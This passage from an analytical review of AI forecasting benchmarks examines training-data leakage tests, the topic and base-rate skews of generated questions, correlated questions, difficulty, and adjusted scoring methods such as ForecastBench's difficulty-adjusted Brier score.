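| Jump at cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| | Kimi K2.6 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| | GPT-5.5 | +0.034 | 0.053 |
| Comparison with GPT-5 | Qwen3.5 | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| | Kimi K2.6 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
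| | MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of these estimates is significantly above zero. Two are significantly below it, which suggests that GPT-5 was an imperfect control and that the comparison may have subtracted too much. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055, as expected with a control that is too weak.

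Zhang and Stadie did find an effect for GPT-5.5 when they compared its backtest with live forecasts from its relatives GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. ForecastBench had archived these forecasts, which can't contain memorised outcomes because they were submitted live. At GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, its advantage over those two models dropped by 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). They think the earlier test gave only 0.034 because its controls, with cutoffs in January 2026, had memorised some of the same outcomes.

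This is probably real leakage, but its size is uncertain. Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. A false cutoff in April 2026 also produced a significant jump of 0.030, and false jumps reached 0.048 across all the checks. Moving the assumed cutoff 60 days earlier should have produced a jump of about 0.042 but gave −0.017, though only 18 questions came from before that earlier date. The twins also showed that a jump can be twice the true inflation.

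The method finds contamination when it is large and well documented. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9 percentage points at its own cutoff relative to newer models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5. Neither showed a significant drop at the other dates tested. But for GPT-5, the method gave a seemingly impossible −12 points, because the control models did relatively better on the later problems for reasons unrelated to GPT-5's cutoff.

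### What this means for generated questions

An insignificant result does not rule out sizable inflation. The tests in the table would often miss an inflation of 0.04, which is more than twice the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on FutureSearch's questions. Qwen3.5's developer gives only 2026 as the cutoff, so the model may have trained on outcomes from both before and after July 2025. Equal leakage in both periods would cancel out in the comparison.

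More questions would help here, unlike with the usual check, and software can write them. Lowering the smallest detectable effect from 0.053 to 0.015 takes about twelve times as many independent questions. The GPT-5.5 test had roughly 130 from the 90 days before the cutoff, so it would have needed about 1,600. FutureSearch's agents wrote slightly fewer than that in a week.

Researchers need to handle dates carefully, though, because questions that resolve before their deadline mostly resolve yes. If a batch has a deadline of 31 December and a model's cutoff is 1 December, nearly all the questions resolved before the cutoff will be yeses, and the scores could jump for that reason alone. Regular batches with staggered deadlines would reduce this problem if researchers sorted the questions by deadline instead of by when the answer came in. ForecastBench's dataset questions already have fixed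 dates, but Zhang and Stadie left them out of their main analysis because their answers are table entries rather than events.

Machine-written wording may also affect how much a model can use its memory. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 problems from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models were, on average, 2.2 percentage points more accurate on problems from papers published after their cutoffs than on problems from earlier papers. But when models had to fill in missing words in abstracts from the same kind of papers, they usually did worse on those published after the cutoff. Turning the papers into problems seems to have made the papers harder to recall.

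If rewording lowers w, it reduces the inflation itself, but it could also make the usual check less sensitive while some leakage remains. Those problems took more than five steps of reasoning, whereas anyone who remembers that New Glenn flew can answer a forecasting question about it in any wording. In the closest experiment in *Test of Time*, which used news events from Wikipedia, rewording reduced GPT-4o mini's drop after the cutoff from 7.6 points to 5.0.

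Both estimators also assume that the model has no web access. Search results can reveal the outcomes of events from before or after the training cutoff, so this leakage doesn't necessarily cause a jump at the cutoff. In the TimeSPEC tests by Zhang and colleagues, nearly all the leakage on post-cutoff questions disappeared when the models forecast without search.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to measure leakage by setting each market's forecast date before the outcome could have reached either the training data or the saved posts. This works only while there are enough recent markets and the cutoffs are accurate. Live forecasts don't have this problem, and they can be saved for testing future models. ForecastBench's archive gave Zhang and Stadie their cleanest reference for GPT-5.5, and any generator that keeps its live forecasts will build up a similar archive.

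## Which topics and outcomes the questions cover

Even a live test without leaks measures forecasting only on the subjects its questions cover. Nobody can draw a random sample of future events, because there is no list to draw from. The source of the questions therefore determines which subjects they cover, and it also affects how often the answer is yes and how many questions depend on the same event.

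### Two weeks of news, twelve topics

Four-fifths of FutureSearch's seeds were news articles. The GDELT articles covered events from the previous two weeks, and the Media Cloud ones were at most five days old. FutureSearch spread the GDELT sample across countries and kinds of event but didn't pick subjects. Bosse and colleagues then used a program to sort the 1,499 finished questions into twelve groups of similar texts, which GPT-5.2 named:

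| Topic | Share | One of the questions, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory and policy actions | 22.5% | Will the US approve the eye drug reproxalap? |
| US government and public policy | 12.6% | Will reported US measles cases reach 2,000? |
| Macroeconomics and markets | 11.7% | Will Spain's bond yield end the year below France's? |
| International security and diplomacy | 11.2% | Will a NATO member shoot down a Russian drone? |
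| Court cases and investigations | 10.0% | Will prosecutors file a new indictment against James Comey? |
| Gaza war diplomacy | 8.1% | Will New Zealand recognise Palestine? |
| Sports and politics forecasts | 6.5% | Will Coco Gauff be tennis player of the year? |
| Atlantic hurricanes and extreme weather | 5.6% | Will there be at least four major hurricanes? |
| Iran nuclear program oversight | 4.1% | Will inspectors get into Fordow or Natanz? |
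| Commercial space launches and regulation | 3.9% | Will India's Gaganyaan test capsule lift off? |
| COP30 climate negotiations | 1.9% | Will the closing session start on 23 November or later? |
| Elections and vote outcomes | 1.9% | Will Nitish Kumar still lead Bihar at year's end? |

The group names describe the questions only loosely. All five published examples under "Elections" are about state or local politics in India, and the space group includes a question about Boeing's 737 production. The topics also make it easy to tell when FutureSearch wrote the set. Gaza and Iran account for 12% of it, and a set written a year earlier or later would have had a different mix.

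Revenue forecasts for S&P 500 companies in 2030 and 2035 made up the other fifth of the seeds, yet no group covers companies' products or sales. Science and technology are also nearly absent. No group covers AI, computing or medical research, and the closest questions are about rocket launches and drug approvals. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that news seeds favour current affairs over science and technology.

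### The skews of other tests

In ForecastBench's 2024 question bank, 52% of the questions were about security and defence, almost all of them from the conflict database ACLED. Sampling equally from each source reduces that share, but each source covers a narrow range of topics. For example, most of the health questions are about whether a vaccine for some disease will exist by a certain date. In a table that Paleka and colleagues reprint, the topics of market questions also vary by source. Sports made up 51% of Polymarket's questions and 2% of Metaculus's, while science and technology made up 2% of Polymarket's and 24% of Metaculus's.

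Metaculus has 17 categories, including AI, space and nuclear risks, and question authors choose among them. Metaculus says its spring 2026 bot tournament covered all 17, but that doesn't show how many questions each one had. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sorted 113 yes/no questions from the spring 2025 tournament into its own topics. It counted 35 on domestic politics, 29 on geopolitics and conflict, and only six on science and technology. One of the six was whether Starlink's website would list Lesotho as having service.

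Question sets built from news also vary in topic. Politics, culture and health make up 58% of the questions in *WorldReasoner*. *FutureSim* describes its topics as more representative of important events than those on prediction markets, though Al Jazeera's editors decided which events were important.

People who write questions by hand also neglect some subjects. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, a list of questions from 2026 had 148 tagged "Business", 42 "Technology", 13 "Health" and 5 "Environment".

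### Why slow and obscure subjects drop out

News covers the world unevenly. Paleka and colleagues point out that it reports schools closing in Nevada but not schools staying open in Washington. This unevenness can give away the answer in a backtest, but in a live test it only affects which topics the questions cover. A generator will write many questions about a famous war and few about a steady fall in battery prices.

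The checks then remove questions that are hard to verify. FutureSearch's prompt rules out questions that rely on reports that might never appear, which helps produce clear answers but also excludes some useful questions. Its own example of what to avoid is whether global investment in AI would pass $150 billion, which many investors would want to know. OpenForesight, the training set made from news, also lost a lot of material at this stage, and Chandak and colleagues report that 39% of their articles produced no valid question.

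Deadlines exclude still more. FutureSearch's questions had to resolve within eleven weeks, so a text about a company's revenue in 2035 could only inspire a question about something due by New Year. An agency can approve a drug in eleven weeks, but finding out whether the drug reduces deaths takes years. This may also explain why Metaculus's bot tournament had so few science questions compared with the main site, since most of its questions ran for one to eight weeks. (The two counts used different definitions of the topic, so the comparison is rough.)

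### Who should choose the subjects

According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, question topics should come from real decision-makers, or forecasting risks becoming a "parlor game". The company says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations, emerging risks and problems with little data. It complains that even ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup.

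Bosse and colleagues' partial answer is that users can choose the domain through the seeds they supply. A health ministry could use its own briefing papers instead of GDELT articles. The researchers also suggest focusing on important areas such as biosecurity and AI development.

I think this partly answers the objection. Seeds change the subject of the questions, but the same checks and deadlines still apply. A briefing paper on pandemic preparedness might yield a question about whether an agency will publish its plan by December, although the ministry wanted to know whether the plan would work. Good Judgment's preferred alternative, a competition with topics nominated by public and private decision-makers, would face some of the same limits, because someone still has to be able to determine the answers.

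### How much the topic changes the score

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) tested four models without web access on 150 market questions, 25 in each of six categories. Their accuracy was 84–88% on geopolitics, but 40–56% on finance and 48–60% on sports. GPT-5 got 84% on geopolitics, 64% on politics, 56% on finance and 52% on sports. It would therefore score 74% on a test split evenly between geopolitics and politics, but 54% on one split evenly between finance and sports.

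Each category has only 25 questions, and geopolitics may look easy because most feared events don't happen. The paper's Brier scores are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 reportedly got 88% of the geopolitics questions right with a Brier score of 0.40, but a forecaster whose probabilities fall on the correct side of 50% that often can't score worse than 0.34. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence level, so the model may have reported its confidence in "no" when the scoring required the probability of "yes".

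Li and colleagues had a larger sample, about 1,500 Polymarket questions from the second half of 2025 onward. The four Claude models' overall Brier scores ranged only from 0.183 to 0.192, but Claude Opus 4.1's scores varied more by topic, from 0.102 on geopolitics to 0.205 on sports. No topic was easy for every model. Opus 4.6 did worst on geopolitics, at 0.229, but that could be chance because the score is based on only 34 questions.

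The mix of topics can change how models rank. Opus 4.1 beat Sonnet 4.5 on science and technology, 0.159 to 0.178, and lost to it on sports, 0.205 to 0.195. In a test with only those two topics, Sonnet would rank first if more than about two-thirds of the questions were about sports. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), where models bet on prediction markets, most of the settled bets are about the weather, so the overall win rate mainly reflects weather forecasting.

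One remedy for uneven topic coverage is to reweight the topics. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, did this for 19 general language-model benchmarks by removing questions from over-represented areas. Scores shifted substantially on some benchmarks, such as the medical test PubMedQA, but barely moved on others. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) recommends that forecasting benchmarks report scores separately for different groups of questions. In its main comparison of seven models, differences between questions explained 85% of the variation in Brier scores, and differences between models explained 0.5%. Bosse and colleagues report only overall scores, but FutureSearch has released most of the questions with their answers, so anyone who runs a model on them could calculate its scores by topic.

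### Most answers are no

Of FutureSearch's questions, 29.1% resolved yes and 70.6% resolved no; the rest were annulled. About 30% of Metaculus's yes/no questions have resolved yes. The yes share was 22% among the 113 questions from Metaculus's spring 2025 bot tournament and about 12% among 200 ForecastBench market questions from autumn 2025.

Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always no. Their examples include Canada Post and its union ratifying a labour agreement, and various EU policy deadlines. Announcements make news and delays are common, so questions generated from news probably include many of this kind.

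The models expected too many of these events to happen. Their average forecasts ranged from 0.37 to 0.42, which is 8 to 13 percentage points too high. If a forecaster's average is off by d, its calibration error is at least d², so this bias alone added between 0.006 and 0.016 to each model's Brier score. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 was 0.015, so differences between models on such a set could partly reflect their tendency to give low probabilities.

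How much does someone earn by just expecting nothing to happen? The answer depends on the set:

| Probability given to every question | FutureSearch, 29% yes | Metaculus bots, 22% yes | ForecastBench markets, 12% yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On FutureSearch's set, always answering "no" is right 71% of the time but scores worse than always answering 50%. The best constant forecast is the base rate, which scores about 0.207. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but always forecasting 30%, Metaculus's historical rate, would have scored almost exactly the same. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.134 is 35% better than the base rate's, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.179 is 13% better. In Li and colleagues' test without web access, the constant forecast scored 0.216 and the Claude models were only 11–15%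 better.

Forecasters could do much better by varying their answers by type of question than by giving every question the same probability. Suppose that half of FutureSearch's questions were about announced plans and similar changes, and that 10% of those resolved yes. The other half would then have resolved yes about 48% of the time. A forecaster who could tell the two types apart and answered 10% for the first and 48% for the second would score 0.170, beating Gemini 2.5 Flash without researching any of the events. The 50% and 10% are invented, but someone could find the real figures by labeling the released questions.

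Expecting delays is part of good judgment, but a developer can teach it to a model in one sentence. Metaculus already tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly, and FutureSearch gives the same advice in its forecasting prompt. A large gain from a sentence like that would be weak evidence of how well the model understands EU politics. The status quo can also mean "yes", as it did in the question about Nitish Kumar, who was already Bihar's chief minister.

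ForecastBench's templates have even more extreme base rates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that past questions resolved yes 0% of the time for tenfold spikes in conflict, 0% for new vaccines and 99% for swimmers keeping their world records. The paper also describes a baseline that uses no language model. The baseline gives each dataset question the past yes rate for its template and copies the crowd's forecast on market questions. On 400 questions from two rounds, its Brier score was about 0.104. None of three outside AI systems beat the baseline significantly overall, but the paper's own system did, with a score of about 0.083.

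Rare events are a particular weakness, and real data contain too few of them to study well. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) therefore had 24 models forecast events in computer games. They could replay each game 1,000 times from the same point, so they knew the true probabilities. In a city simulator based on SimCity, every model overestimated rare events. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true average was 1.5%.

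None of the models beat a constant forecast of 5% on those questions. That comparison is harsh, because the constant forecast takes advantage of the fact that Lee and colleagues chose only events with a true chance of at most 5%. Sixteen models did beat a base rate taken from other cities. On less extreme questions, the models' errors went in both directions, so they weren't simply biased towards yes.

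### Why 121 questions about Gaza count for fewer

If a ceasefire in Gaza holds, it affects the release of hostages, the number of aid trucks and perhaps the date of Israel's next election. A forecaster who is right about the ceasefire will do well on many of these questions at once. As with ForecastBench's share prices, the equivalent number of independent questions is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the total number of questions, m is the number in each group, and r is the average correlation between two questions in the same group. To compare two forecasters, r should be the correlation between their score differences on the two questions. FutureSearch's 121 Gaza questions form one group, so n and m are both 121. If r is 0.1, they are worth 121 / 13, or about nine independent questions.

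Nobody has measured r for this set, and it surely varies by topic. When GPT-5.2 compared 15 random pairs from each group, eight of the Gaza pairs and 11 of the Iran pairs had people, places or events in common. None of the regulation pairs did, but even tiny correlations matter in large groups. If r is 0.01 within every topic and there is no correlation between topics, the 1,499 questions carry as much information as about 540 independent ones. If r is 0.1, they carry as much as about 80. Telling apart the forecasters who said 70% and 60% in the earlier example took about 660 independent questions.

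This also weakens a check that Bosse and colleagues ran on their ranking. They resampled their results 10,000 times, and Gemini 3 Pro came first every time. Resampling usually redraws single questions as though they were independent, which makes a ranking look more secure than it is. Redrawing whole groups of related questions would be a better test, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that such corrections still understate the uncertainty when the groups are few.

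Correlation between questions can greatly reduce the information a benchmark provides. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about maintaining industrial machines, has many variants of each underlying rule. Questions based on the same rule had a measured correlation of about 0.9, so thousands of questions provided only as much information as about 130 independent ones, too few to separate the three leading models. The loss may be nearly as large for ForecastBench's questions about French weather stations, whose temperatures have an average correlation of 0.93. Some of that correlation arises because the stations share the same seasons, and the correlation between the yes/no answers could be lower.

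### Winning by betting on one event

Related questions also give contestants a reason to gamble. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who gambles picks a winner and answers every question as if that candidate had already won, instead of honestly estimating each probability under both winners and averaging the two.

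Suppose each party has a 50% chance of winning the election, and each of 100 policies has an 80% chance of being adopted under a Republican president and a 20% chance under a Democrat. The honest forecast for each policy is 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. Someone who assumes the Republican will win forecasts 80% every time and can expect a score of 0.16 if the Republican wins and 0.52 if the Democrat does. The average is 0.34, much worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25, but this strategy still beats the honest forecaster about half the time. If another contestant assumes the Democrat will win, one of these two will almost certainly finish first, as in the earlier coin-flip case.

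The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to structuring the answers "to maximize my probability of winning", and also considered how many rivals had made similar predictions. Paleka and colleagues doubt that language models are consistent enough to gamble like this on their own, but a developer competing for part of Metaculus's $50,000 prize pool could program a bot to do it. A model can also win this way by accident, because when dozens of models with different leanings enter a test, the top one may just have leaned towards what happened.

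FutureSearch instructs its question-writing agents to avoid questions that let a forecaster bet on a few shared causes. But each agent works from one article and has no access to the other agents' questions, so it could write another question that depends on the same ceasefire as a hundred others. A program with access to the whole set could limit the number of questions per event.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. The forecast dates must also change from one period to the next, so that each big event is still uncertain in only one of the tests. With three periods, each with a different election at even odds, the gambler in the example would have to guess all three winners to beat the honest forecaster, a one-in-eight chance.

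## How hard the questions are and whether they separate better forecasters from worse

A question set reveals little if careful and careless forecasters get the same scores on it, even if it covers many unrelated subjects. This happens when the answers are obvious, because everyone scores close to zero, and when the outcomes are pure chance. Bosse and colleagues give the roll of a die and the future price of Apple shares as examples of questions where nobody should expect to beat the known odds for long.

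Useful questions are uncertain, but research can reduce the uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss and a court ruling both look like 50% to someone who knows nothing about them. No one can expect to beat a Brier score of 0.25 on the coin toss (lower is better). But if reading the court filings justifies a forecast of 90% or 10%, a careful reader averages 0.09 on rulings like this one, which is 0.16 better than someone who forecasts 50%.

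A forecast near 50% doesn't show that a question is a good test. When FutureSearch released its filtered set of 1,417 questions, it described them as hard partly because many of its own forecasts fell between 20% and 40%. Those forecasts show that the answers weren't obvious, but flips of coins with known weights could get the same forecasts, and better forecasters would have no advantage in predicting them.

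### Finding the evidence and weighing it

Bosse and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of finding useful information (research difficulty) from the difficulty of turning that information into a good probability (judgment difficulty). Research and judgment partly substitute for each other. Someone who looks up how often large earthquakes happen needs less intuition about them, and someone who understands a government's interests may not need to find a statement of its plans.

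One FutureSearch question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on reuse and recycling between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The house had repeatedly scheduled the vote that year without holding it. But Brazil was about to host COP30, the United Nations climate summit, and an environmental group in Congress had listed the bill among the laws it wanted to show there. The house passed it on 29 October, 12 days before the summit opened.

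Liptay and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 forecast this question twice, using web pages saved beforehand. In the first run, the agent failed at research, making 17 searches but none about the COP30 summit or the climate, and gave the bill a 30% chance. In the second run, it found the connection with the summit but still gave only 35%, which looks more like a failure of judgment. FutureSearch's best forecasting system gave 70% and called the summit a strong political catalyst.

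### Five models and two sets of notes

FutureSearch tested five models in two stages to find out whether better forecasters scored higher on its original 1,499 questions. First, an agent searched the live web and wrote up what it found. Then a model received those notes and gave a probability in a single response, without searching further.

| Forecasting model | Brier score | 95% interval | Refinement | Calibration error | Author of the notes |
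|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.123–0.146 | 0.085 | 0.013 | GPT-5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141–0.157 | 0.076 | 0.018 | GPT-5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.146–0.163 | 0.067 | 0.015 | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.155–0.176 | 0.063 | 0.022 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.168–0.191 | 0.054 | 0.026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The first three models read the same notes, so the differences among them come from how they used the evidence. The same is true of the last two. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each worked from its own research, so the 0.016 gap between them could come from better notes, better judgment or both.

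The intervals for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini overlap, which might suggest a tie. Each interval mostly reflects luck in which events happened, though, and that luck affected both models alike. When Bosse and colleagues redrew the questions at random and compared the two models on each new sample, GPT-5 came out ahead 99.1% of the time. (Links between the questions make this figure too confident, as with the overall ranking.)

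GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Mini came from telling apart more clearly the events that happened and those that didn't, as the refinement column shows. Because 29.2% of events happened, the uncertainty term is about 0.207 for every model. Adding calibration and subtracting refinement gives GPT-5 a score of 0.018 − 0.076 + 0.207 = 0.149 and GPT-5 Mini a score of 0.015 − 0.067 + 0.207 = 0.155, where lower is better. GPT-5 Mini was better by 0.003 on calibration but worse by 0.009 on refinement.

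The larger model did better in both families, and the newest model did best overall, as one would expect if the questions reward ability. But the models' reasoning settings also differed. GPT-5 Mini ran at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5, so the gap between them may understate the effect of size. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with reasoning off and Gemini 2.5 Pro with it on, so the gap between those two probably overstates the effect.

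In a cleaner test, Liptay and colleagues later gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same prompt and GPT-5 notes that its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had received. On the 1,417 filtered questions, the newer model scored 0.129 and the older one 0.138. The difference is 0.009 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.016), so the questions can separate two consecutive versions of a strong model, but only barely.

### Events decided before the research

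The questions' window opened on 15 October and research began six days later, so some answers were already known, as with the question about a US government shutdown. A related question was whether at least three states would pay to keep national parks open during a shutdown in that window, and an agent could check what states were already doing.

Another published question was whether at least ten hostages would leave Gaza alive under a negotiated deal between 15 October and the end of the year. FutureSearch's agents wrote it before the October ceasefire. Hamas then released the last 20 living hostages on 13 October, before the window opened, so the answer was almost certainly no by the time anyone researched it.

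FutureSearch hasn't published a count of such questions. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134 on the full set and 0.138 after the filter removed 82 questions, so its average on the removed ones must have been about 0.06, less than half its average on the rest. This hints that many of the removed questions were easy because the events were already decided.

Questions that are already settled improve every model's score more than they change the ranking. If 5% of a set is settled and every model scores zero on that part, each gap between models shrinks by 5%, so a gap of 0.015 would have been about 0.016 without those questions. The ranking changes only if some models miss the news or misread the criteria. For example, one question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a strike of at least a week after 15 October. They had walked out on 13 October, and the Opus agent at first concluded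 that the answer was already yes. It corrected this two steps later, because the criteria excluded strikes that began before the window.

### When the ranking depends on who does the research

FutureSearch's filtered set comes with a frozen collection of web pages, so Liptay and colleagues could test research and judgment together and then judgment alone. In the first test, four agents each searched the collection and made forecasts. In the second, the models read GPT-5's notes from October 2025 and couldn't search.

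| Model | Own research | GPT-5's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

FutureSearch's *Opus 4.6 does better research, Gemini 3.1 has better judgment* reports that Opus led Gemini by 0.012 when it did its own research but trailed by 0.012 when both read the same notes. It describes both gaps as statistically significant.

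The evidence on how hard the questions are is stronger than the evidence on whether they separate better forecasters from worse. Gemini's score with the notes improved from 0.141 to 0.129 when it was given a longer prompt containing forecasting advice, a change as large as its lead over Opus. The published results don't include Opus with both the notes and the longer prompt. An agent that searches can also reconsider over several rounds, while a model with fixed notes responds only once, so Opus may have had less time to think as well as less information when it was given the notes.

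The post also says that GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 "barely moved" between the two tests. Their Brier scores did change little, but two components of those scores changed a lot. With GPT-5's notes, GPT-5.4's refinement rose from 0.057 to 0.068 while its calibration error rose from 0.010 to 0.026. The better evidence helped it distinguish events that happened from those that didn't, but its probabilities matched actual frequencies less closely. Grok 4.20 shows the same pattern. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor refinement, because a developer can adjust a model's probabilities using its record on earlier questions. With no calibration error, GPT-5.4 would have a Brier score of about 0.130.

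FABench, the backtest set on 1 July 2026, provides separate evidence that research drives the rankings. Wang and colleagues tested eight newer models with and without search. The amount a model gained from searching correlated strongly with the number of pages it read per question (a rank correlation of 0.83) but only weakly with how well it did without search (0.24). Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most and gained the most. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but when given search it opened less than one page per question and gained less than average.

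Although eight models is a small sample, and models that read more may differ in other ways, a leaderboard of agents seems to reflect how much they read as much as how well they judge what they read. That may not matter to someone who wants a tool that researches and forecasts by itself, but Liptay and colleagues' results suggest that a different model might be the best choice for someone who plans to give it a file of evidence.

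### Whether extra effort pays

Bosse and colleagues also tested whether more work on the same questions would improve the forecasts. They drew 500 questions at random and had an agent break each one into three to five smaller questions, which GPT-5 researched and forecast. Gemini 3 Pro then used these results and the original notes to forecast the 500 questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 (95% interval 0.122 to 0.161) to 0.132 (0.115 to 0.149).

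The version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of resamples and no better in 5.6%, so the improvement narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for significance even in a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.11. Calling the improvement significant, as the paper's abstract does, is therefore generous.

The extra research also happened on 23 October, two days after the original research, so it could have included newer information. A fair control would have been a second round of ordinary research, done with the same effort on 23 October. Without one, the experiment can't show whether any benefit came from the subquestions, the additional searching or the newer information.

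The breakdown of the score makes fresh news a less likely explanation. Newer information should help a forecaster distinguish events that will happen from those that won't, but refinement, which measures this ability, fell from 0.091 to 0.083. All of the improvement came from calibration error, which dropped from 0.026 to 0.008. Subquestions may have made Gemini's probabilities more realistic, perhaps by making it consider each step that had to happen first. Chance could also have contributed, because the calibration error of Gemini's ordinary forecasts was only 0.013 on the full set, so they happened to be unusually poorly calibrated on these 500 questions.

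FutureSearch's best forecasting system gives stronger evidence that better forecasts were possible. Its steps include averaging repeated runs, supplying forecasts of related questions and correcting probabilities using past calibration. On 1,367 of the filtered questions it scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for the Opus 4.6 agent. The interval for that difference, 0.006 to 0.017, excludes zero. The system cost $1.68 per question in model calls and searches, about three times as much as the agent.

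A simple average of four agents achieved much of that gain, scoring 0.125. The average and the full system had the same refinement, 0.081, so the system's advantage came from calibration (0.002 for the system against 0.007 for the average). Overfitting would likely show up in calibration, and Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that their system may be overfitted to these questions. The advantage might shrink on a set with a different share of yes answers.

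They also tried to show that the questions were hard but possible to forecast well. Opus forecast 200 difficult questions eight times each, and on 75 of them some runs gave probabilities above 50% and others below. But a model whose forecasts for a coin toss varied between 46% and 54% would produce the same result, so disagreement between runs shows that the model is unsure without showing that a better forecaster would know the answer.

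Human experts reviewed the questions on which the Opus agent scored worst and those on which it did worst relative to FutureSearch's system, 130 in all. They found a serious error in the agent's reasoning on 24 of them. This count is conservative because it includes only errors that the agent repeated in a second run. Even so, most of the bad scores seem to have come from reasonable forecasts of events that turned out the other way.

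On about a quarter of FABench's questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 75% every time would also do worse than that on a quarter of the questions. Wang and colleagues treat the agents' result as a weakness to explain, and some of it surely is, since they traced failures to agents that trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements or applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

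### Scores of newer models

The older test can't fairly measure the newest models. When Liptay and colleagues tried it on Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, the model appeared to use knowledge of events after October 2025. FutureSearch therefore tested newer models on its later question set, BTF-3, between June and August 2026. The combined score works like a Brier score, with each numerical question counting three times as much as a yes/no question.

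Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120 (95% interval 0.113 to 0.128), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.132 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.135. FutureSearch's own system, which combines several agents' forecasts, had the best (lowest) score, 0.116. The set clearly separates Opus 5 from the models below it, but the differences of 0.002 to 0.005 among Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are not significant. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, from "low" for Astra to "xhigh" for both versions of Opus, so the ranking may change if they all run at the same setting.

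Opus 5's training data end in May 2026, close to when FutureSearch set the questions. FutureSearch looked for signs that the model had memorised outcomes and found none. Most of Opus 5's biggest wins came from giving low probabilities on questions about whether something would happen by a deadline, where simply expecting delays helps.

Opus 5's 0.120 and Gemini 3 Pro's 0.134 come from different questions, and one set could be easier than the other, so the 0.014 difference doesn't measure how much models improved. No individual model appears on both of FutureSearch's leaderboards, so the scores can't be compared indirectly either. Running Opus 4.6 on the newer questions would allow an indirect comparison.

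### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

ForecastBench has this problem on a larger scale, because its superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and new models keep joining. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that the latest models had no questions in common with the superforecasters. ForecastBench addresses this with the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) introduced in October 2025. The adjusted score subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score on that question, so a poor score on a hard question counts less against the forecaster.

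For market questions, ForecastBench estimates difficulty as the market's squared error on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster who submitted exactly that price would have an adjusted score of zero, and one who did better than the market would have a negative score. ForecastBench then adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions to everyone's result, so that it can be read like an ordinary Brier score.

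Here is how the adjustment can reverse a ranking. Two invented forecasters answer equal numbers of questions, but A's were easy for the market and B's were hard:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Market's Brier score on the same questions | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Difference from the market | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Adjusted score, after adding the average difficulty of 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

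A's raw score is far better, but A did worse than the market and B did better, so B ranks first after the adjustment.

Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' scores. The method, called two-way fixed effects, treats each score as a sum:

bᵢⱼ = aᵢ + dⱼ + luck

Here bᵢⱼ is forecaster i's Brier score on question j, aᵢ is how badly that forecaster usually does, and dⱼ is how hard the question is. A program finds the values of a and d that best fit all the scores. A question gets a high d if everyone does badly on it, including forecasters who usually do well.

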